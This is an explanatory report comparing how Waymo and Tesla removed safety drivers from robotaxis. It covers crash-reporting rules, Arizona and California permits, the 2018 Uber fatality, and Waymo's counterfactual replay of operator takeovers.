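# Removing Safety Drivers from Robotaxis: Waymo and Tesla Compared

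## What a safety driver does and what can count as evidence for removing one

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Companies that develop robotaxis start with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when needed, and they later remove that person. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened rides with no employee in the car to the general public in the Phoenix area on October 8, 2020 (Waymo, 2020). Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began giving rides without that employee in January 2026.

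Which company had better grounds for removing the employee from the car can't be judged from the dates alone. It depends on what the employee was doing there, and on how much a company can learn about how its cars would drive without the employee while one is still on board.

### The job in the driver's seat

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, described the safety driver's job in a rule it proposed in January 2025 and has since withdrawn. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) uses the term "fallback personnel" for specially trained people who continuously supervise a prototype and use any of its controls to prevent a hazardous event. In practice, the driver watches the road and the car's behavior, steers or brakes when something looks wrong, and afterwards reports what happened so that engineers can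 study the recording. Each switch from automated to human driving during a test is called a disengagement. NHTSA explained that the person is there to make up for any deficiency in the system, whereas a system without one has to respond safely to every driving situation by itself.

The usual terms for this difference come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, and the people inside are passengers.

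Level 2 and Level 4 differ most when something breaks. SAE International (2016) uses the word "fallback" for the response when a system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The response is either to keep driving or to bring the car to a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside. The driver is responsible for this at Level 2, and the system is at Level 4. (At Level 3 the system drives but may need a human to take over.) If a camera fails at 40 miles per hour, a Level 2 car needs an alert person within a second or two, while a Level 4 car should need nobody.

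SAE International's *Automated Driving* calls its levels of driving automation descriptive rather than normative, so a Level 4 system is not necessarily safe. Having a person at the wheel does not determine a car's level. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the federal order on crash reporting, counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to become one, whether or not a safety operator is on board. A Waymo test car with a safety driver is therefore a Level 4 prototype, while a private Tesla running FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to owners, is a Level 2 car, even though the two look much alike from the street.

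A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather its makers designed it for. NHTSA's example is Drive Pilot, a Level 3 Mercedes-Benz system for private cars. California approved it only for highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A robotaxi's domain is typically a mapped part of a city. Evidence that a car doesn't need a safety driver applies only to a particular domain, and it weakens as that domain grows.

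### Halfway arrangements

Between a staffed driver's seat and an empty car there are several intermediate arrangements. In order of decreasing human control they are:

1. **Driver's seat.** The employee has the steering wheel and pedals and can correct any error that he or she notices in time.
2. **Passenger seat.** The employee can stop the car but has no steering wheel, and so cannot swerve or pull out of another vehicle's way. Tesla's term for this person is a safety monitor.
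3. **Chase car.** The robotaxi is empty apart from any riders, and staff follow it in another vehicle. They can reach it quickly, but can prevent a crash only if they have some means of stopping it from behind.
4. **Remote staff only.** People at a distance help a car that is stuck or unsure, usually too late to affect a collision that develops within seconds.

Companies skip steps, return to earlier ones, and remove employees from one part of a service at a time, so a phrase like "Waymo removed its drivers in 2020" is imprecise. Waymo said in its October announcement that between 5 and 10 percent of its rides in 2020 were already driverless, but only for early riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Members of the public who used its Waymo One service at that time still had an employee monitoring the ride. On October 8 every ride became driverless, but Waymo said in the same announcement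 that trained operators would return later that year to add capacity and serve a larger area than the driverless cars covered.

So the removal was divided first by rider group and later by area. A company can also divide it by hour, removing the driver only late at night; by road type, keeping staff in the car on freeways; or by vehicle, running a few unstaffed cars among many staffed ones. The non-disclosure agreements also limited the evidence, because the first people to see how Waymo's cars behaved without a driver could not tell anyone.

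### What a company can offer beforehand

Before it empties the seat, a company can draw on six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles and disengagements | How often trained drivers saw a need to step in, and whether that is becoming rarer on the same roads | How many takeovers prevented a crash; cautious drivers and harder streets both push the count up |
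| Counterfactual simulation (a computer replay of what would have happened had the safety driver not taken over) | An estimate of how many crashes the drivers prevented, and how severe these would have been | Whether the simulated car and road users behave as real ones would |
| Staged tests, on a closed track or in simulation | Whether the car copes repeatedly with a chosen hazard, including one too dangerous to try in traffic | Anything about hazards that nobody thought to stage |
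| Hazard analysis and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) | Which failures the company considered, what it did about them, and why it accepts the remaining risk | How often those failures occur on the road, unless the case contains good data |
| Outside audit | Whether people with no stake in the launch find gaps in the company's process or argument | The crash rate; auditors also depend on what the company lets them see |
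| Crash record from another place | How the cars did on real roads with nobody in the seat | Whether the result carries over to other streets, speeds, weather or software |

None of these has an agreed passing threshold. NHTSA observed in January 2025 that industry standards for automated driving sometimes include general performance metrics but do not define how to measure them or which values are acceptable. It added that existing test methods cannot conclusively determine whether an automated driving system is safe. When a company says that its car is "acceptably safe", it has normally chosen the threshold itself. The threshold may still be reasonable, but readers should want to know what it was and whether the company set it before or after seeing the results.

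### The crashes that are missing from the record

A safety driver is in the car to prevent crashes, and the crashes he or she prevents don't appear in the crash record. A low crash rate over many supervised miles therefore doesn't show by itself that the car would be safe without the driver.

In a hypothetical example, a car would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, but safety drivers prevent 19 of those crashes, so the record shows one. If human drivers on the same roads crash four times per million miles, the car seems four times safer than they are, although without a safety driver it would crash five times as often as they do. In general, if the car alone would crash at a rate *r* and the safety driver prevents a share *s* of those crashes, the recorded crash rate is *r*(1 − *s*). Removing the safety driver raises the rate to *r*. The crash record alone cannot determine *r* and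 *s* separately, so a mediocre system with excellent safety drivers can have the same record as a better system with less effective ones.

Disengagement counts give some evidence of how safe the car would be without a driver, but not enough. If the drivers in the example took over 500 times, those takeovers could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 500 crashes, so the car's crash rate on its own could be anywhere from 1 to 501 per million miles. Counterfactual simulation is meant to narrow that range, so it is stronger evidence than a raw count of takeovers, provided the company publishes enough about the method for others to judge it.

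The distortion also varies by type of crash. A safety driver can do little about a van that runs into the back of the robotaxi at a red light, so data from supervised miles include almost all such collisions. The data are least complete for crashes caused by the robotaxi's own mistakes, which matter most in deciding whether to remove the driver.

Rare events pose a separate problem because it takes many miles to estimate how often they happen. As a rule of thumb, if a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death before mileage alone could show that it does no worse. Tesla owners have driven far more miles than that using FSD (Supervised), but every car had a driver whose job was to intervene,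 so the record omits the crashes those drivers prevented. More supervised miles would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct that omission.

Tesla's early crash record in Austin is a reason for concern about its system, but a poor estimate of how the system would do unsupervised. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 paid miles between the launch and January 2026. The news site Electrek put this at one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers by Tesla's own figures. For most of that period, an employee who could stop the car sat inside it, so the cars alone might well have done worse. On the other hand, the total includes a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour, the kind of contact that human drivers often never report. Grzelewski also quotes David Zipper of the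 MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one.

A company can get a record without this gap only by driving with no employee in the car, which is the step it wants to justify. It can partly avoid this problem by starting with a few cars on easy streets, which exposes few people to risk while the miles build up. Whether driverless miles count as prior evidence depends on which removal they are meant to justify. Driverless miles in Phoenix after October 2020 could not have supported the decision to open the Phoenix service, but they could support a later decision to open one in another city.

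### What companies must report

Most of the public crash data comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021, after Waymo had opened its Phoenix service, and last amended in April 2025. The order binds the manufacturers and operators it names, and it applies if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. Under the current version, in force since June 16, 2025, a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to a hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. It must report lesser crashes of automated driving systems by the middle of the following month if it expects property damage above $1,000, or if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Fines can reach $27,874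 per violation per day.

Level 2 systems have higher reporting thresholds. Their makers don't have to report a crash that led only to property damage or a tow, and they may never learn of some crashes because private owners drive most of the cars. A scrape that a robotaxi company must report would usually go unreported if it happened to a Tesla owner using FSD (Supervised), so crash counts from the two kinds of driving are not comparable.

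Comparisons over time have a similar flaw because NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says that companies previously had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, and the most serious ones within a day. The agency argued that one-day reports heavily burdened companies, while its own follow-up often took several days. The looser rules took effect the month Tesla launched in Austin, so they cover Tesla's whole robotaxi record but only the later part of Waymo's.

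NHTSA publishes the reports as data files that include the company's name, the vehicle model, the month of the crash and details of the scene. Companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the three items outsiders would most want: the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. Without the narrative, outsiders often cannot tell how the collision unfolded or what an employee in the car did about it.

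Companies also do not have to disclose how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so the crash counts are not adjusted for exposure, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns. Anyone who wants a crash rate must get the mileage from the company or estimate it. The Order does not cover disengagements or near misses, so companies do not have to report the takeovers that would help fill in the missing crashes unless a state requires it.

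### No federal approval

A company does not need federal approval to remove a safety driver. Federal vehicle standards cover such things as brakes, lamps and crash protection, but include no performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA stated in 2025 that a car that meets these standards can generally carry an automated driving system without the agency's approval. A company needs a federal exemption only if the vehicle itself departs from the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel or pedals. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis of that kind in 2026. Waymo's Phoenix minivans, by contrast, were Chrysler Pacificas, an ordinary production model. NHTSA's power applies mainly after a removal, when it can investigate defects and seek recalls.

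NHTSA's 2025 proposal came closest to a federal checkpoint. It would have placed vehicles with and without fallback personnel in separate tiers with different requirements, and an independent assessor would have examined the applicant's safety case. But the scheme was voluntary, and acceptance would not have been an assurance of safety. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing the comments it received and progress on its other initiatives.

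A replacement is some way off. On September 3, 2026, the US Department of Transportation promised the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, but Fischer points out that the strategy creates no binding duties. The standards were still at the pre-rule stage in July, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

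The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Brooks (2026) objected in House testimony that the draft would still allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) called the SELF DRIVE Act the "leading AV bill", but it had not yet become law.

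States control licensing, registration and traffic law, so any permission a company needs to remove the safety driver has come from them. California requires permits before a company tests or carries passengers without a driver, while Arizona and Texas for years required much less.

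## Waymo in Chandler, 2017–2020

Arizona was one of the states that required little of robotaxi companies. Waymo first carried the general public without a safety driver in Chandler and other suburbs southeast of Phoenix. The service opened to the public in October 2020, three years after Waymo's first tests there with an empty driver's seat. Waymo published its main safety evidence about three weeks after the opening, most of it from 2019.

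### From one ride to a public service

Waymo's first passenger ride with nobody in the driver's seat took place in Austin in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office (Waymo, 2017). The car was a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The ride is poor evidence about the Chandler service, which used a different vehicle on different streets.

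In April 2017 Waymo started an early rider program in the Phoenix area. Members hailed a Chrysler Pacifica minivan through an app, and every van had a safety driver. On October 19 the company began testing vans in Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat, and its chief executive, John Krafcik, announced the tests on November 7. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reported that an employee rode in the back seat. According to Fox Business' *Waymo's Self-Driving Milepost*, this employee's only control was a button that made the van pull over. Tesla's safety monitors in Austin later had a similar role, but on rides with paying passengers rather than tests.

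Krafcik said that early riders would be the first members of the public to use the vans without a driver. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, quoted him saying that this "wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo". Yet when Waymo launched its paid service, Waymo One, in December 2018, it kept a safety driver in the car. In 2019 it began giving rides with no employee on board to a few hundred early riders, who had signed non-disclosure agreements. By early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

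Waymo suspended passenger service in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When it opened driverless rides to the public on October 8, the service covered about 50 square miles, slightly more than the city of San Francisco. Existing Waymo One members got access first, and new riders could join over the following weeks. Every ride was driverless at first, perhaps partly because of the pandemic. Waymo planned to bring back rides with an operator after it finished installing barriers between the front seats and the passenger cabin.

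### Why tests came before the public

A company can justify a few driverless test miles long before it can justify a public service, because the expected harm grows with the distance driven. Suppose the software would cause one injury crash every 500,000 miles. The expected number of such crashes would be 0.13 over the 65,000 miles that Waymo drove without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020, but about 12 over the 6.1 million miles it drove with operators in 2019 alone, had no operator been there to intervene.

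Tests are also easier to control than a public service, because the company chooses the street and the hour and can call the cars back when something goes wrong. A public service has to take people anywhere they want to go in its area. Unlike pedestrians and other drivers in Chandler, early riders had agreed to take part.

Testing without an operator on board also let Waymo learn things it otherwise could not, such as what passengers do when a car stops and no employee is there to explain. The low mileage limited the risk, but it also meant Waymo could learn less about crashes from the tests.

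### What Arizona required

Governor Doug Ducey signed the executive order that covered the early tests in August 2015. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Arizona let companies test cars with or without a person inside. The only rule about the automated driving itself was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* describes this person as an employee, contractor or other authorized person with a US driver's license.

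Companies didn't have to apply for anything. When Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the lack of special permits as part of the state's appeal. Ducey had also set up an oversight committee, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any information from the companies to monitor their safety.

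Ducey signed a second order on March 1, 2018. A company that wanted to run a car with nobody inside now had to state in writing that the car:

- met federal vehicle standards or had an exemption from them;
- could reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a reasonably safe state such as a full stop, if its automated system failed; and
- met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

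The company could send this statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the NTSB noted that the transportation department had no process for checking whether it was true. A company with a person in the car didn't have to send anything. The Arizona Daily Star called these "new, stricter rules", and they were stricter for driverless cars.

Waymo therefore did not need the state to find its software safe. It obtained a permit to run a ride-hailing business in early 2018, as Smart Cities Dive reported, but such a permit is not a test of the driving. The state wrote much of the 2018 order into law in 2021, after Waymo had opened the service to the public, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

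### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On March 18, 2018, seventeen days after Ducey signed the second order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, which borders Chandler. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a safety driver at the wheel.

The NTSB found from the car's data that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labeled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

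The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, which avoided sudden stops for false alarms and gave the safety driver time to act. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

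The NTSB judged the driver's inattention to be the probable cause, but Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two people to one in the fall of 2017. It had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, even though the company had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

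The NTSB called what happened to the driver "automation complacency," meaning that people watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same trip 73 times before. Complacency makes the effect of removing drivers harder to estimate, because drivers may prevent a smaller share of crashes as the software improves. A company is most likely to consider removing its drivers when the software has become good, which is also when they may be watching least closely. Better software and less attentive drivers both make takeovers rarer, and a company can't tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

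Although safety drivers were a weak safeguard, Uber's cars needed them because the software left emergencies to the driver by design. The drivers did prevent some crashes, though not reliably. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in one of these a driver took control to avoid a head-on collision.

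The death changed little in Arizona's rules. Ducey suspended Uber's tests on March 26, and Uber closed its Tempe test operation in May. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of a research institute for automated driving, and his chief of staff, Kirk Adams, told the Arizona Daily Star that allowing the tests had not been wrong. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other companies could still test exactly as Uber had. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit. When Waymo opened to the public eleven months later, Arizona still required only the written statement.

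### How Waymo replayed the takeovers

Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) announced two papers at the end of October, one containing road data and the other describing how the company decides that a car is ready.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees, covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven without one from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars drove day and night on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. The paper counts every contact with another road user or object, including one in which a pedestrian walked into the side of a stopped van.

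They also counted contacts that never happened. Each time an operator took over, Waymo used counterfactual simulation to estimate what the van would have done otherwise:

1. **Replay the van.** Waymo gave the software the van's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the van's movement over the next few seconds. It used the version of the software that had been running at the time.
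2. **Look for an overlap.** It compared the simulated path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the van never occupied the same space as another road user, the check ended there.
3. **Let the other person react.** If there was an overlap, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, including their reaction time and how hard they can brake or swerve.
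4. **Estimate the harm.** If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the van hit.

The third step matters because the operator's takeover also affects other people. Schwall and colleagues describe a van that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the van keeps slowing in the replay while the car behind follows its recorded path, the car hits the back of the van, although a real driver would probably have braked.

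Waymo found a contact in 29 of its replays of operator takeovers, less than 0.1 percent of the total. Operators must therefore have taken over at least 29,000 times in 2019, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Most takeovers were unrelated to safety.

### What the contacts were like

There were 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of those counted as simulated were real collisions that would have been worse if the operator had not intervened, so Schwall and colleagues counted them at their simulated severity. They used the severity classes of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics.

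| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected (S0) | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10 percent chance of a minor or worse injury, no airbag (S1) | 1 | 8 |
| The same, with an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle (S1) | 3 | 5 |
| Severe, life-threatening or critical injury (S2 and S3) | 0 | 0 |

On the miles with an operator, the vans had 19 real contacts, or 3.1 per million miles. Adding the 27 that happened only in simulation gives 46, or 7.5 per million. By this rough estimate, the operators prevented 59 percent of the contacts the vans would have had alone.

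The gap is larger for the worst crashes. Over the same miles, two real collisions were severe enough to deploy an airbag, and another five reached that level only in simulation.

In the most severe event, which was simulated, another driver turned left across the van's path at an intersection, and the van braked but still hit the other vehicle. The collision's severity was close to the boundary between S1 and S2. In another simulated event, late at night, a car traveling toward the van in the wrong lane struck it at 29 miles per hour after the van had stopped.

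Schwall and colleagues reported that Waymo had had only one collision without an operator. It happened in September 2020, the month before the public opening, when a car ran into the back of a Waymo van that was gradually slowing. The impact set off the car's airbags. The researchers extended the driverless data to the end of September to include the collision.

The van never left the road or hit a fixed object, and it never struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. In all eight airbag-level events, another driver broke a traffic rule or failed to yield. Schwall and colleagues wrote that "nearly all" of the 47 events involved an error by someone else, but the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* reported that Schwall had told journalists that all of them did.

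Waymo's own judgment that others were at fault in nearly all the collisions deserves some care, because a van's behavior can make a collision more likely even when another driver is at fault. In four simulated collisions, the van turned right across the path of a car that was trying to pass it on the right. In three other events, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a van that had just stopped. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that the stops may have surprised those people.

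### How far the simulation can be trusted

The replays have less room than invented scenarios to diverge from how people behave, because everything up to the takeover really happened and only the next few seconds are simulated.

The weakest part of the simulations is how they model other road users. Waymo's models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real people vary, and a driver looking at a phone may not respond at all. Schwall and colleagues accepted that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers with no simulated collision might have ended in a crash if the safety driver had not intervened.

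These errors probably don't cancel out. Waymo found 29 contacts and cleared tens of thousands of takeovers. If it wrongly cleared only one in a thousand, it missed about as many contacts as it found. That error rate may be too high, since many takeovers were routine and happened with nobody nearby. But Waymo applied its models of human behavior only when the first replay showed an overlap, so it could have missed a case in which the van's different movement would have led another driver to hit it.

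Other limits are smaller. The simulation ended at the first impact, so it left out second collisions, although Schwall and colleagues calculated that a worse second impact is rare on such roads. Waymo also tested the 2019 software rather than the version the public rode with in October 2020. Engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve the newer version, so replaying them would have made it look better than it was.

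Waymo published diagrams and descriptions of the most serious events but did not release its behavior models or the recordings, so outsiders could not repeat any of this work.

### What 65,000 driverless miles could show

One contact in 65,000 miles is too little data to estimate the crash rate precisely. It works out at 15 contacts per million miles, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 86. The rate estimated from the replays is 7.5 per million, which would predict about half a contact over this distance. The single collision is consistent with that estimate and with a rate several times higher.

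The driverless miles are even weaker evidence about severe crashes. No severe crashes occurred in them, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could have been as high as one every 22,000 miles. The 6.1 million miles with operators don't settle the question either. Even if the replays are entirely accurate, zero deaths over that distance is compatible with a death rate about 40 times the US average. Schwall and colleagues said their mileage was too small for meaningful conclusions about the frequency of severe crashes.

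Waymo also treated 2020 inconsistently. It left out that year's miles with operators because pandemic traffic in the Phoenix area was not typical, but its total of 65,000 driverless miles runs through September 2020 and includes some driven in the same unusual traffic.

The larger data set is more useful for minor crashes. Schwall and colleagues considered it big enough to detect moderate to large differences, and said that Waymo's contact rates compared favorably with those in studies that record ordinary drivers. They gave no figures for this and warned that a valid comparison was difficult. Police records are a poor benchmark because they leave out most of the light contacts that Waymo counted.

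Brad Ideas' *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a favorable commentary, estimated that a good driver would have 40 to 60 events of all sizes in 6.1 million miles. Waymo's 47 events fall within that range, so the case for "superhuman" driving depends mainly on who was at fault and how minor the events were. The claim may still be correct, because a driver who almost never causes a crash is better than average even if other people keep hitting the car. But the case relies on Waymo's own account of each event.

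The driverless miles showed that Waymo's vans could complete ordinary trips in this area with no employee on board, and that riders were willing to use them. Remote staff could confirm what a van had detected or give it more information, but Waymo said that nobody drove the vans remotely.

### Who decided that the vans were ready

The other paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, covers the hardware, the driving behavior and the company's operations. Waymo said it had used these methods to decide on the October opening.

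Early in development, engineers conduct a hazard analysis. They start with something that could go wrong, such as the main computer losing power at speed, and work out what would keep the car under control. Waymo's safeguards included backup computers, power sources and steering. To test driving behavior, the company staged difficult situations on closed courses and in simulation. It also estimated how the vans would perform over many miles of ordinary driving, as in the replays by Schwall and colleagues.

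Waymo relied heavily on the scenario tests to assess the risk of severe crashes, because the road data were not sufficient. Neither paper included the results of these tests. Waymo began publishing simulation studies of serious crashes in 2021 and published a paper on its safety case in 2023, both too late to help anyone assess the Chandler service before it opened.

Everyone who signed off worked for Waymo. The Waymo Safety Board, a company body, resolves safety issues and approves new safety activities. For each new step, staff review the results of every method in order and combine them with their engineering judgment. Waymo approves the step if it finds that the car would create no "unreasonable risks to safety".

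The paper gives no numerical thresholds. Waymo said that it sets "rigorous performance criteria" for each operating environment, but the paper does not state what they were in Chandler or whether the vans met them easily. Waymo had some reason to avoid a single pass mark, since there was no accepted standard, but it could have published its requirements for the scenario tests and the vans' results. Five years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) proposed more explicit criteria for these reviews.

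### What outsiders could check before the opening

Before October 8, 2020, almost no safety data on Waymo's Phoenix-area operations was public. Waymo had issued a general safety report in 2017, but it first disclosed its Phoenix mileage and crashes in papers released at the end of October 2020, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Pulls Back the Curtain On 6.1 Million Miles*, which reposted a report from The Verge. The federal government had not yet issued its order on crash reporting. California required annual disengagement reports, but only from companies that tested there, and Arizona had no comparable requirement.

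By October, Waymo had a full year of replayed takeovers and some experience with empty vans, on fairly slow roads and in good weather. This evidence reasonably supported a small service, if the unpublished scenario tests were as good as the company believed. Chandler residents who shared the road with the vans could not have known this at the time, and had to rely on Waymo's judgment and on a state that had not asked to see the evidence.

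## Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, 2021–2023

In California, unlike in Arizona, a company needed permits from two state agencies before it could carry the public without a safety driver. Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), both removed their safety drivers in San Francisco under these permits. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public first, in February 2022. It lost its permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

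### The permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which automated cars may use the state's roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes any paid service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber and Lyft, decides who may carry passengers. When the CPUC issued its first permits for paid rides, it described four programs, each of which requires a DMV permit (CPUC, 2022).

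| CPUC program | DMV permit required | Fares | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Testing with a driver | No | Before 2022 | Before 2022 |
| Driverless Pilot | Driverless testing | No | November 2022 | June 2021 |
| Drivered Deployment | Deployment | Yes | February 2022 | February 2022 |
| Driverless Deployment | Deployment | Yes | August 2023 | June 2022 (late night), August 2023 (all hours) |

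Companies did not have to go through the programs in a fixed order. Waymo could charge for rides with a specialist in the car nine months before it could give the public free rides without one.

The permits also limited where and when the cars could drive. In February 2022, Cruise could charge for rides with a safety driver only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could do so at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour, in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

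San Francisco had no authority over any of these permits. Its transport agency, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), could file comments and protests like anyone else.

### What each permit required

To test with a safety driver, a company needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, and trained drivers with good records. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also required the company to test the car under controlled conditions first and to determine for itself that road testing was safe. The company had to report crashes within 10 days and disengagements once a year.

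The California DMV's 2018 rules for driverless testing mostly concerned what would happen if something went wrong. A company had to certify that its car was a Level 4 or 5 system and that staff would monitor it continuously and could talk to the passengers. It also had to train its remote operators and write a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with the car. It had to tell the city which roads it would use, at what hours and with how many vehicles, but it did not need the city's consent. The rules set no minimum mileage and no maximum rate of crashes or disengagements, and they did not require a safety case. A company had to send the DMV a safety assessment only if it had published one.

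An application for deployment contained more evidence. The company reported its test miles, test methods, and every collision that caused an injury or more than $1,000 of damage, with the cause and the remedy. It certified that it was "satisfied, based on the results of the tests and validations", that the cars were safe, and signed its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV also had to be satisfied, so it could refuse a weak application. But the rules did not define "safe", and the company could choose its own tests.

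The CPUC added a passenger safety plan for driverless service and collected data every quarter. It largely left the driving itself to the DMV.

SFMTA pointed out in April 2023 that the DMV required reports of crashes and disengagements under testing permits but required neither under deployment permits. Companies still had to report crashes to NHTSA, but the state was asking for less information just as the cars began to drive more miles with nobody at the wheel.

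Before the safety drivers were removed, outsiders could compare the companies on one figure, the disengagement rate from their annual reports. In the year to November 2021, Waymo reported 292 disengagements in 2.3 million miles in California, or about one every 8,000 miles. Cruise reported 21 in 876,000 miles, or about one every 42,000. By this measure, Cruise was about five times better than Waymo shortly before Cruise opened its service to the public.

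The comparison provides very little information about safety. Companies had to report only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. Each company decided which takeovers were needed, so one with a narrower definition would have looked better. Waymo's operators in Chandler had taken over at least once every 210 miles in 2019, so the California figures probably covered a small share of all takeovers.

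### Waymo takes out its specialists

Waymo began carrying selected members of the public in San Francisco in August 2021, in electric Jaguar I-PACEs with a specialist at the wheel. In March 2022 it started rides with nobody at the wheel, but only for employees. These rides did not need a CPUC driverless permit, because employees testing their own company's cars are not members of the public. The CPUC approved Waymo's Driverless Pilot permit on November 18, 2022, which allowed Waymo to give the public free driverless rides.

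Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, which announced the employee rides, justified the decision mainly by the company's experience. It cited the driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs, six months of San Francisco rides with specialists, and millions of miles on the road and billions in simulation. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company's main focus was a system whose performance would "transfer well between geographies and product lines". The announcement gave no crash or takeover rate for San Francisco.

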